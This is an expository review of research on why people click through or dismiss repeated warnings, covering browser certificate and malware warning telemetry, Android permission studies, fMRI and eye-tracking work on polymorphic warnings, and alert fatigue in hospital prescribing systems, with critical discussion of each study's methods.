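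Google has replaced the Chrome certificate warning that users clicked through 70.2% of the time, though that figure still circulates as a measure of how people treat such warnings. After a redesign in Chrome 37, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, so click-through fell from 63% to 38%.

### Why laboratory and field rates differ

Laboratory studies of Firefox certificate warnings found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, while Akhawe and Felt measured 33% outside the laboratory for a similar design. Changes in the wording may explain part of the difference, and the laboratory setting probably explains another part. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated an experiment by Sunshine and colleagues with a more representative group of people, 46% said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task, according to Akhawe and Felt.

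A participant in a university study can assume that the university won't let anyone steal their password, and leaving the page means failing to do what the experimenter asked. At home, the same person can give up on the page and look for the information elsewhere.

People also click through less often when more is at stake. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt also describe, 57 participants saw a certificate warning while logging into a bank's website. Some used their own passwords, and others played a role and used made-up ones. Overall, 53% clicked through, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. The 36% figure is close to the rate for Firefox in the field, although the participants used Internet Explorer.

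Laboratory studies usually report the share of people who clicked through a warning, while browser telemetry reports the share of warnings that people clicked through. Someone who visits the same misconfigured site every day counts once in a laboratory study but dozens of times in telemetry. This would tend to make telemetry rates higher. People who agree to share data with a browser maker may also worry less about privacy, which would raise the rates too.

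If habituation depends partly on familiar surroundings, it would make people click through warnings more often in the field than in the lab. Certificate warnings show the opposite pattern, probably because lab participants' sense of safety and the pressure to finish the task influenced them more strongly.

Laboratory click-through rates are not always higher than field rates. None of the 20 Firefox users in the shopping study fell for the phishing sites, while the field click-through rate for a later Firefox phishing warning was 9.1%. The two results are compatible, because a sample of 20 could easily include nobody who clicks through even if the true rate is 9%. The shopping study also used real purchases and credentials, and its participants didn't know it was about security, so they had more reason to behave as they would at home.

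### The commonest certificate error

Akhawe and Felt found a pattern in Chrome that they consider a sign of warning fatigue, their term for people paying less attention to frequent warnings. Chrome's certificate warning covered several errors and explained each in its opening paragraph. The three common errors were an untrusted issuer, where the browser doesn't recognise the organisation that vouches for the certificate; a name mismatch, where the certificate belongs to a different web address; and an expired certificate.

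| Error | Share of Chrome certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time within which about half of the click-throughs took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name mismatch | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

The more common the error, the more often and the faster people clicked through it, which is what habituation would produce. The speed matters because 1.7 seconds is hardly enough time to read a page of text. Across all errors, people who clicked through generally decided sooner than people who left. Of those who clicked through, 47% had decided within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for 47% of those who left to decide.

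But the comparison covers only three errors, and they differ in more than frequency. As Akhawe and Felt point out, a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so a regular visitor expects it. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked the day before, so the warning is a surprise. A person who expects a warning and knows the site can make a quick but reasonable decision.

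Untrusted issuers might also be more common on unimportant sites, where people have less to lose. Akhawe and Felt reject this explanation because the type of error made little difference in Firefox, where users confirmed 80% to 88% of exceptions for each common error. That comparison is less convincing than it seems, because Firefox recorded the type of error only for users who had already clicked twice to get past the warning, and most cautious users would have left by then.

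The data also can't show whether any one person's attention declined. Firefox's telemetry didn't follow individual users, and most Chrome users saw too few warnings for a separate analysis. Chrome recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings on about 4.5 million installations in just over a month, an average of fewer than four per installation. A hospital prescriber may see that many alerts in a morning. If people had habituated to certificate warnings, it was probably over a longer period or through other dialog boxes that looked similar.

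Some users were paying attention. Firefox's final dialog had a pre-ticked box to remember the exception permanently, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time. In 14.6% of cases, they opened the dialog and then cancelled. But users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

People with more technical knowledge may click through warnings more often. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Users of Chrome's daily test version bypassed 54.8% of malware warnings, more than double the rate for the standard version. Akhawe and Felt didn't measure skill directly, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning. If the pattern is real, confidence could explain it just as well as habituation could, since Linux users had some reason to believe that malware wouldn't affect them, although they had no such protection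 against phishing.

### The reasons users give

Telemetry records what people do but not why, so Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just heeded or clicked through a real warning. Experience sampling means questioning people during their normal activities, rather than in a laboratory or weeks later.

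They had many reasons, which depended on the context. The study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented people from making good decisions. It attributes the remaining problems to a range of smaller misunderstandings that vary with the situation, and states that this contradicts older work. Egelman co-wrote both this study and the one that blamed habituation ten years earlier. The warnings had changed considerably in the meantime, so both conclusions could be right for their time.

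However, surveys probably underestimate habituation. If it happens outside awareness, as Vance and colleagues hold, people can't report it as a reason. Someone who dismissed a warning without reading it may look at the page afterwards and sincerely say they trusted the site. People who dismiss warnings by reflex may also dismiss the survey. The result is therefore good evidence that context matters, but it is weaker evidence against a role for habituation.

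Click-through rates also suggest that context matters. Between August 2012 and mid-2013, the weekly click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9%, although the warning's design stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the rate depended on which sites triggered the warning. Chrome also displayed it when a reputable site loaded an advertisement from a malicious source, and visitors who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox silently blocked such advertisements, and its click-through rate stayed within one percentage point of the monthly average.

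Later field data from Chrome fit this explanation. Users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites that were new to them, but on some days they ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they had visited before. This difference shows that people took the site into account, since anyone who had stopped responding to the warning would have treated both kinds of site alike. They could, however, have recognized the site from its address without reading the warning. Familiarity is a poor guide to safety because attackers can compromise reputable sites.

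### Permission and consent dialogs

Click-through rates are less informative for permission prompts than for browser warnings, because allowing access is often the right choice. Researchers have instead studied whether people notice the request, understand it and agree with the outcome.

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Repetition may have contributed to the low attention, but people who can't interpret a list have little reason to read it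 even the first time. A study at a single point in time can't separate these causes.

Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied what apps did after installation. They gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a protected resource, such as the user's location, and collected 27 million records. They then interviewed the participants about a selection of these events. At least 80% of participants would have preferred to prevent at least one of the events, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Their preferences depended on context, in particular whether they expected the app to need the data at that moment. People who had accepted the permissions at installation evidently hadn't agreed to everything that followed. But asking every time wouldn't have been a solution, because there were about 750,000 records per person.

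In *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, Harbach analysed 28 days of telemetry from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome and 25,706 survey responses. When websites asked to use their location or send notifications, people most often ignored or dismissed the prompt rather than answering it. They found prompts more annoying and disruptive when they didn't allow the request. Most respondents gave a rational reason for their decision, as in the survey about browser warnings, but both findings rely on people knowing why they acted.

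A field experiment on consent dialogs avoided that problem by varying the dialog itself. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed different versions of a consent request to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users consented more often when the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the long legal text that people must accept before installing most software. They consented less often when the wording was more polite or the buttons made it clearer that the choice was voluntary.

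Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. Every version made the same request, so differences in what people were asked to share can't explain the result. The result could still reflect habit as much as habituation. Some users may also have believed they had no choice, which is usually true of a licence agreement.

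## What do brain scans and eye tracking show about repeated warnings?

A group of researchers, most of them initially at Brigham Young University, measured attention to warnings more directly than click logs can. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes and mouse cursors while the same warnings appeared repeatedly. Brain activity and eye movements declined with repetition, but declined less when a warning kept changing its appearance. In a three-week field experiment, people also adhered to warnings less and less, and varying the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of that drop. It is less certain that lower attention caused the drop in adherence.

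### How a scanner measures repetition suppression

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the blood's oxygen level, which follow changes in the activity of nearby nerve cells. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) used fMRI to measure the brain in voxels, cubes 3 mm across, every two seconds. The blood takes several seconds to respond, and a new image appeared every 3.5 seconds, so the responses to successive images overlapped.

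To separate the responses, researchers fit a regression to the signal from each voxel:

y(t) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + other terms + noise

Here y(t) is the signal at time t. The curve x₁(t) is the expected signal from a voxel that responded only to images on their first showing, x₂(t) is the same for their second showing, and so on. The fitted values β₁, β₂ and so on estimate how strongly the voxel responded to each showing. The other terms account for influences unrelated to repetition, which in the study by Kirwan and colleagues included head movement and image size.

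Repetition suppression is a fall in β from one showing to later ones. Researchers usually test for a downward slope across all the showings and look for clusters of neighbouring voxels where the slope is consistent across participants. They measure recovery by subtracting β for the last showing on one day from β for the first showing on the next.

### Repetition within one session

*Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) reported the group's first scans, which showed that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply as images repeated. It fell for both ordinary software and security warnings, but more steeply for warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a large drop by the second exposure to a warning and smaller drops after that. *Spotted* (NC State, 2015), a reposted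 news report, gives the number of exposures as 13.

The 2015 paper also introduced the group's polymorphic warning. The researchers had drawn up twelve ways of changing a warning's appearance, and the scans suggested that four of them held attention best:

- adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark
- turning the background red
- making the warning jiggle as it appears
- making it zoom to a larger size

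Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, scanned 25 people and found that the polymorphic warning resisted habituation better than ordinary warnings in brain regions related to attention. They then tested the four best of its twelve variations on another 80 people, who used their own computers while software recorded their mouse movements as a proxy for attention, and habituation was again weaker. Choosing the four from one set of scans will favour some that did well by luck, so testing them on new participants was fairer. The 2015 paper also combined fMRI with mouse tracking and tested the same kind of warning, so the two papers may share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, used eye tracking and also found that a polymorphic warning was more resistant to habituation.

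Kirwan and colleagues later scanned 22 people to compare warnings with neutral images more closely. The participants saw 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software, such as Word and Excel, six times each, and pressed a button to indicate whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience. Brain activity changed with repetition in fifteen clusters of voxels. It fell in thirteen and was still falling at the sixth showing. It rose in the other two, which belong to the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people's minds wander.

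Three brain regions responded more strongly to warnings than to images of software. One was the right anterior insula, which other researchers have linked to the anticipation of unpleasant events. But in all three regions, the response to warnings fell with repetition about as fast as the response to software. In parts of the visual system the response to software fell faster, the opposite of what the group reported in 2014. It is therefore unclear whether people habituate to warnings faster or slower than to other images.

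The check for tiredness was also incomplete. By the end of the session, a new image still produced a stronger response than a repeated one almost everywhere, so general tiredness can't explain most of the decline. The exception was the right anterior insula's response to warnings. This region responds less to ordinary software, and all the new images showed ordinary software, so the comparison can't distinguish tiredness from habituation there. Including a few warnings that each participant saw only once would have made that possible.

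### Five days of scans

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues' 2017 paper and the longer 2018 paper by Vance and colleagues report the same scanning experiment. Fifteen people each had a scan at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day, they saw 40 real warnings four times each and rated how severe the warnings were. Half of the warnings always looked the same (the static condition), and the other half went through the four polymorphic variations every day. The papers describe a session as containing 260 warnings, but 100 of those images showed ordinary software, which leaves 160 warnings.

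An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average number per image fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The time participants spent fixating fell less, from 2.3 to 2.1 of the three seconds that each image stayed on the screen, although the 2017 paper calls the loss of attention dramatic.

In the eye-tracking data, each repetition within a session reduced participants' fixations by about 0.25, for a total drop of roughly 0.76 over a day's four showings. Participants regained 0.37 overnight, about half of the day's loss, so they started each day with slightly fewer fixations than the day before.

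It is unclear whether recovery weakens over the week, as habituation theory predicts. In the scans, four regions recovered overnight, but the recovery was no longer significant on the fifth day. A direct test found no steady weakening. The 2018 paper reports a steady weakening in the eye-tracking data, but its statistic (χ² = 2.64 with one degree of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

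Polymorphic warnings slowed the decline without stopping it:

| Loss of fixations per repetition | Static | Polymorphic | Share of decline prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | 0.31 | 0.20 | 35% |
| Across the five days | 0.115 | 0.091 | 21% |

In the published results, the scans showed a difference between static and polymorphic warnings across days in only two brain regions. Neither was the insula, where activity fell most clearly over the week. Polymorphic warnings didn't produce more overnight recovery either. These results are more modest than the account in a summary of a talk by Kirwan (Fox School of Business, 2017), according to which repetition suppression occurred for the static warnings but not for the polymorphic ones.

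The eye-tracking results also concern only the rate of decline. Participants initially made about 0.7 fewer fixations on polymorphic warnings than on static ones, probably because two of the four variations moved and the eye can't settle on a moving image. The researchers adjusted for this by setting both starting points to zero. Without the adjustment, the published coefficients imply that polymorphic warnings attracted fewer fixations in all twenty showings. But fixation counts may be a poor measure of attention to animated warnings.

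### Three weeks of app permissions

Participants in the scanner did not have to decide whether to obey warnings. For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and asked students to use it every weekday for three weeks. Each day, the students installed three apps from a list of ten and ranked them. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested.

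Some apps requested one of four risky permissions: to charge purchases to the user's credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time or sell web-browsing data. The researchers told the students to reject these apps and tested them on the four permissions beforehand. They also claimed to have no connection with the store and so no way of knowing whether its apps were safe. They counted cancelling the installation of a risky app as adherence.

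One group of students always saw the same design of the permission warning. For the other group the design varied among 16, half of them animated, and each student saw four in rotation for a few days before moving on to another four. The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, about a third of which listed a risky permission.

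| | Static | Polymorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 55 | 47 |
| Adherence at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Adherence after three weeks | 55% | 76% |
| Fall in percentage points | 32 | 11 |

This experiment is the best evidence that repetition makes people's decisions worse and that a warning's appearance matters. The researchers assigned the two designs at random, the students used their own phones, and each new app came with a different list of permissions, so a student who stopped reading would miss something. The students also knew which permissions to refuse, so ignorance can't explain why they later accepted them.

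Some of the decline probably had causes other than habituation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet adherence remained much higher in the polymorphic group. That is a good reason to think the lack of harm doesn't explain the 21-point difference at the end, but it doesn't show that habituation caused the 11-point fall in the polymorphic group, which could equally reflect boredom with a three-week assignment.

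Something other than attention could also explain the difference between the groups. All the students in the polymorphic group said afterwards that they had noticed the changes. Some may have guessed that the warnings were the real subject of the study, or assumed that a warning someone had put so much effort into must be important. Another 32 students left the study early. If the groups started out the same size, more students dropped out of the polymorphic group, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious.

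Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings, which fits the overnight recovery seen in the brain scans. This result is borderline because it is significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in the predicted direction but not the opposite one.

### Notifications that look like warnings

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether habituation to everyday notifications spreads to a security warning that people have never seen before. The 600 online participants sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notification showed the participant's score and stayed until the participant clicked "continue". It was designed to look like the box in which Firefox asks for the user's location.

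Each participant saw one security message, which imitated one of four Firefox dialogs. Half saw it after the first picture, before any notification. The others saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications. About 60 people saw each message at each point. The location request looked most like the score notification, followed by a request to install a browser extension. The other two, which asked about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside a document), looked quite different.

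The table below converts the published regression results into percentages and into changes between the first and fifteenth pictures.

| Message | Clicked through with no earlier notifications | Clicked through after 14 notifications | Change in response time | Change in mouse speed (pixels per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25% | 46% | −1.1 s | +0.10 |
| Extension request | 25% | 39% | −0.7 s | +0.11 |
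| Save a program | 3% | 3% | −0.5 s | +0.32 |
| Open macros | 13% | 8% | +0.1 s | +0.18 |

After the notifications, people clicked through the two look-alike messages more often, but not the two dissimilar ones. The result is fairly solid for the location request, but significant only in a one-tailed test for the extension request. The dissimilar messages provide weak evidence that a distinct design protects people, because so few participants clicked through them. For the save message, 3% is about two people, and the confidence interval runs from an 86% fall in the odds of clicking through to a sevenfold rise.

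Response times mostly fit the idea that habituation spreads further between similar messages. Vance and colleagues treat the response time for the save message as unchanged, although its fall has a p-value of 0.021 in their table. They interpret faster mouse movement as a sign of less attention and conclude that mouse speed also supports the importance of similarity. But mouse speed doesn't fit the idea, because it rose most for the two messages that looked least like the notification. Either mouse speed is a poor measure of attention to these dialogs, or inattention spread to all of them.

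To check for tiredness, the researchers showed other participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security message. These participants responded to the duck no faster after 14 notifications than after none, so tiredness probably didn't cause the changes. But the researchers acknowledge that participants might have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. A participant who had clicked "continue" 14 times might accept a similar-looking location request out of habit, even after reading it.

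A second paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings: How Non-Security-Related Notifications Diminish the Efficacy of Security Warnings*, reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. It concludes that habituation to notifications spreads to security warnings, and that making warnings look different or require a different kind of response reduces the spread. It also suggests that habituation can spread even when a person consciously distinguishes warnings from notifications.

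### From a weaker response to a worse decision

In Kirwan and colleagues' scans, the brain's response to ordinary screenshots of Word and Excel declined much as its response to warnings did, which is a reason for caution about the results. Nobody thinks that having seen Excel before makes people worse at using it. The brain needs to do less work to identify a picture it recognizes. This was reasonable in the scanner, since each static warning was identical every time and a participant who had rated it once could give the same answer again. Skimming a warning is dangerous when its content has changed, for example when a familiar box names a new website.

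Neuroscientists also disagree about what causes repetition suppression. Kirwan and colleagues describe two theories. In one, cells respond less because they have recently been active. In the other, the brain predicts the repeated image and responds less when the prediction is correct. Experiments in which people's expectations changed the amount of suppression support the second theory, although both mechanisms may contribute. If prediction is responsible, a weaker response may mean only that the person expected the warning, and researchers could not tell from it whether the person could still have noticed an unexpected word.

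Vance and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that people might pay less attention to a familiar warning but still obey it because they have already decided on the safe response. They ran the field experiment partly for this reason. But neither experiment in the paper measured both attention and adherence, and the two used different warnings. Polymorphic warnings prevented about a fifth of the five-day decline in fixations but two thirds of the three-week decline in adherence. The field experiment used more variations and replaced them regularly, which might explain the larger effect. Changing designs might also improve decisions in some way that fixation counts don't measure.

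The 2017 paper also concludes from the scans that habituation to warnings is an obligatory biological response, not wilful carelessness. The scans alone can't establish this, because every change in behaviour has some counterpart in the brain. A person who deliberately stopped reading the warnings would also look at them less and would probably show less activity in visual areas. The evidence for an involuntary process comes mainly from earlier habituation research, including experiments in which people looked less at pictures they didn't consciously remember.

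The samples are small. The researchers calculated from a pilot study that four participants would be enough to detect the decline with repetition, because the effect was so large, but that calculation doesn't apply to the much smaller difference between static and polymorphic warnings. The significance tests on the five-day scans also appear to overstate their precision. Their degrees of freedom (597) are close to the 600 averaged measurements, which came from 15 people at five sessions, four repetitions and two designs. Measurements from the same person are not independent, so the scans contain less information than 600 independent measurements would.

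The researchers searched the whole brain for regions where activity declined and then measured the decline in those regions with the same data, which tends to exaggerate its size. The five-day study also used a lenient threshold for individual voxels (p < 0.02), while Kirwan and colleagues later required p < 0.001. The decline with repetition appeared under both thresholds and in the eye movements, so it is unlikely to be a statistical accident, but the regional differences between static and polymorphic warnings could be one.

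Another concern is that participants in the five-day study saw 160 warning images in about 15 minutes, and frequent repetition makes habituation faster. The 2017 paper argues that this makes the test of polymorphic warnings more demanding, since a design that works at that pace should work even better at a normal one. That seems plausible, but the speed of the decline in the scanner still isn't a guide to everyday life. The field experiment is a better guide, because adherence fell there with fewer than five warnings a day. Even that is far more than the few certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt's Chrome users saw in a month.

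### Evidence from other groups

Overlapping teams of the same researchers ran all the imaging and mouse-tracking experiments described here, but other groups have found related effects in behaviour. Vance and colleagues' 2018 paper describes two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed online workers the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. In the first experiment, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more often reduced the proportion who noticed immediately to a third. These experiments are closer to the practical danger than brain scans are, because participants missed new information in a familiar dialog.

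Independent evidence also supports changing a warning's design. In a 2007 laboratory study, which the 2018 paper also describes, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón placed a security dialog's buttons in random positions. In risky situations, participants ignored this dialog less often than a conventional one. The researchers attributed the improvement to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons also disrupts the habit of clicking in a particular place, so the study supports changing designs but doesn't show why the changes work.

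Kirwan and colleagues have published their scan data and analysis code, so other researchers can check whether the results depend on how the group chose its regions and thresholds. A replication would still need new participants.

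## Is dismissal caused by habituation or by warnings that are mostly false?

Both causes probably contribute, and no study has measured how much each one matters. Repetition clearly shortens the time people spend on a warning. It is harder to show that repetition makes clinicians' decisions worse, because the alerts they see most often also tend to be the least informative. Ignoring a whole class of warnings can be sensible when most of them are false, but it means missing every true warning in that class.

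### Responses to one alert over time

If repetition causes dismissal, people should respond well to a new alert and less well as it keeps appearing. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) tested this by following 178 physicians for 36 weeks, using an alert prompting physicians to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive time period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

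Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, put the starting rate in that study at about 50% and the decline at 2.7% per week. At that pace, the rate would fall to about 19% over 36 weeks. A decline of 2.7% every two weeks would bring it to about 31%, which fits the published range, so the 2.7% figure probably applies to two-week periods.

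The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the alert, but they measured the decline by comparing responses early and late in the study, so it could have causes other than habituation. For example, physicians who refer their most suitable patients in the first months have fewer left to refer later, and could reasonably respond less often. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, a news report on the research, referrals to the trial fell faster than responses to the alert. A shortage of suitable patients could explain this, but so could physicians giving the alert less thought while still answering it.

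Physicians left about half of the alerts unanswered even at the start. Repetition of this alert can't explain that, although years of seeing other alerts might.

### Overriding as a habit

Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017) argue in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* that overriding alerts becomes a habit over time. If they are right, a high override rate doesn't show that alerts are useless, because prescribers may override alerts without considering whether they are relevant.

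Members of the same group had shadowed doctors prescribing on ward rounds. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) recount in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* that about half of the orders triggered at least one alert, and that the doctors overrode most alerts and rarely read them.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for signs of habitual dismissal in the logs of a hospital campus in Singapore. They analysed 66,049 instances of one new alert, which 1,152 physicians received between March 2017 and December 2018. The alert warned that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. Physicians could stop the alert by ordering the catheter's removal or giving a reason for keeping it. If they dismissed it instead, it came back the next time they opened that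 patient's record. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the alerts.

The researchers calculated each physician's habit strength, H, from the physician's earlier responses:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + α(aₜ − Hₜ)

Here aₜ is 1 if the physician dismissed alert number t and 0 if they acted on it. The learning rate α determines how quickly the habit forms. H starts at 0 because nobody had seen this alert before. With α = 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.40 and sixty raise it to 0.95. Each alert the physician acts on reduces H by 5% of its current value. The researchers also tried learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1.

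Physicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when their habit strength was higher. In comparisons of responses by the same physician, the odds of dismissal rose by 64% to 81% with each standard deviation increase in habit strength. The link appeared at every rank, from interns to senior specialists. Physicians also became faster, taking an average of 5.9 seconds to deal with their first alert and 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth. They dismissed 57% of all alerts in under two seconds and 13% in under one.

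These results fit a habit, but they fit a deliberate policy almost as well. H is only a weighted average of the physician's past responses, with recent ones counting most. A heart specialist who leaves catheters to the ward team may dismiss the alert every time for that reason, and would still score as having a strong habit. Wang and colleagues found similar results when they replaced H with physicians' past dismissal rates, and they don't claim that habit caused the dismissals.

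The speed of the responses is also ambiguous. On average, a physician received about eight of these alerts for the same patient, so the later ones had little new to read. Dismissing an alert in under a second rules out reading it, but the physician may have already made the decision when an earlier one appeared.

Another of their results suggests that roles or policies mattered. Differences between physicians accounted for 72% of the unexplained variation in whether they dismissed an alert, but only 16% of the unexplained variation in how long they took. If habituation were the main cause of dismissal, one might expect most of the variation to be between the same physician's responses to early and late alerts. However, physicians may also differ in how easily they form habits.

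### Overload and repeated reminders

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue against each other, overload and desensitization (their term for habituation). They analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between January 2010 and June 2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and blood tests, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record.

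The table shows how each factor was related to clinicians' acceptance of reminders, after adjustment for the others. A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30% lower.

| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of acceptance rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits per year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) |
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) |
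| 5 percentage points more reminders that were repeats for the same patient | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) |

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more visits accepted reminders as often as the others, so a heavy workload alone did not appear to reduce acceptance. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, as the overload explanation predicts. But those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference explains this, such as some clinicians having more patients who take many drugs.

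An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts, though the paper's abstract swaps the two figures. The estimate in the table implies that acceptance would fall by about a third if the share of repeated reminders rose from 20% to 40%.

Ancker and colleagues treat this as evidence of overload, reasoning that a repeated alert is often as uninformative as a false alarm. But showing the same person the same message again also produces habituation, so the result can't distinguish the two explanations.

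Responses to repeated reminders don't show which explanation is right either. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of later reminders for the same patient when they had overridden the first, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. This pattern would appear if clinicians had decided that the patient didn't need the test, or if some clinicians override everything.

Causation may also run in the opposite direction. A clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder may well see it again at the patient's next visit. Low acceptance would then produce both more repeats and more reminders per visit. The study compared clinicians' average rates, so it can't show which came first.

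To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65. The researchers think this happened because patients seen later in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of desensitization.

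This is a weak test of habituation. The largest drop usually comes within the first few repetitions, and monthly averages can hide it. The clinicians were also receiving a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year already. If habituation to those had spread to anything that looked similar, clinicians would have paid little attention to a new reminder from its first day, and its acceptance rate would have stayed flat.

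The study shows even less about drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of its drug alerts, which covered both interactions and allergies, so acceptance could hardly have fallen further. Even so, nurse practitioners accepted more of these alerts (0.9%) than physicians did (0.2%).

### An experiment that varied frequency and relevance

The effects of repetition and irrelevance are hard to separate in hospital logs, because the most frequent alerts are often the least useful. Baysari and colleagues varied the two independently in a 2020 experiment. They recruited 127 university students who had never used prescribing software and told them the study was about the software's usability.

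Each student entered 60 medication orders in the training version of a commercial system. Alerts interrupted 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. Within each group, the alerts were mostly relevant for some students and mostly irrelevant for others. A relevant alert pointed to a real error in the order, such as a penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. Everyone then entered 20 more orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of which were relevant.

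| Share of earlier orders with alerts | Earlier alerts seen | Median time on each later alert | Correct responses to later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 30 | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 48 | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent less time on later ones. The relevance of the earlier alerts did not affect how long they spent or how accurate they were. On its face, this favours repetition over false alarms as the cause of inattention.

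But nobody told the students whether their responses were right. They could only discover that the alerts were unreliable by checking each one against the patient's details, so those in the low-relevance groups may never have learned to distrust them. The experiment shows that repetition can shorten attention even when people have little experience of false alarms, but false alarms may still have an effect once people recognise them.

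The shorter times may not have been a problem either. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, and students who spent longer on an alert were no more likely to respond correctly. Baysari and colleagues suggest that students who saw many alerts learned that reading them was unnecessary. Or they may have become quicker readers, having practised on up to 48 alerts instead of six.

The students' errors suggest a different bias, toward finishing the task. The odds of a correct response were about 4.5 times as high when the student had to override the alert as when the student had to cancel the order. Overriding brought students closer to completing their assigned list of prescriptions, and hospital doctors have the same incentive.

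The statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the difference in reading time, because it treats more than 1,200 responses from 127 people as independent. But the difference of about five seconds is large, and it agrees with records the paper cites from an American children's hospital, where staff spent a median of 7 seconds on frequent alerts and 11 seconds on alerts that appeared only once.

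### When it makes sense to ignore warnings

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally. The advice protects them from the direct harm of attacks, but in his view the effort of following it is a far greater burden. He finds that the advice is complex and growing, while its benefit is largely speculative. One of his examples is ignoring certificate warnings, which he says people wrongly attribute to laziness.

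Whether this argument applies to a particular warning depends on how often the warning is true and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that 1 in 200 drug orders is dangerous. The software detects 90% of the dangerous orders and also raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented. For 20,000 orders, they give the following result:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
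| Dangerous orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 1,990 | 17,910 | 19,900 |
| Total | 2,080 | 17,920 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,080 warnings are true, a positive predictive value of 4.3%. The warnings are still informative, since an order with a warning is almost nine times as likely to be dangerous as an average order, and about 78 times as likely as an order without one.

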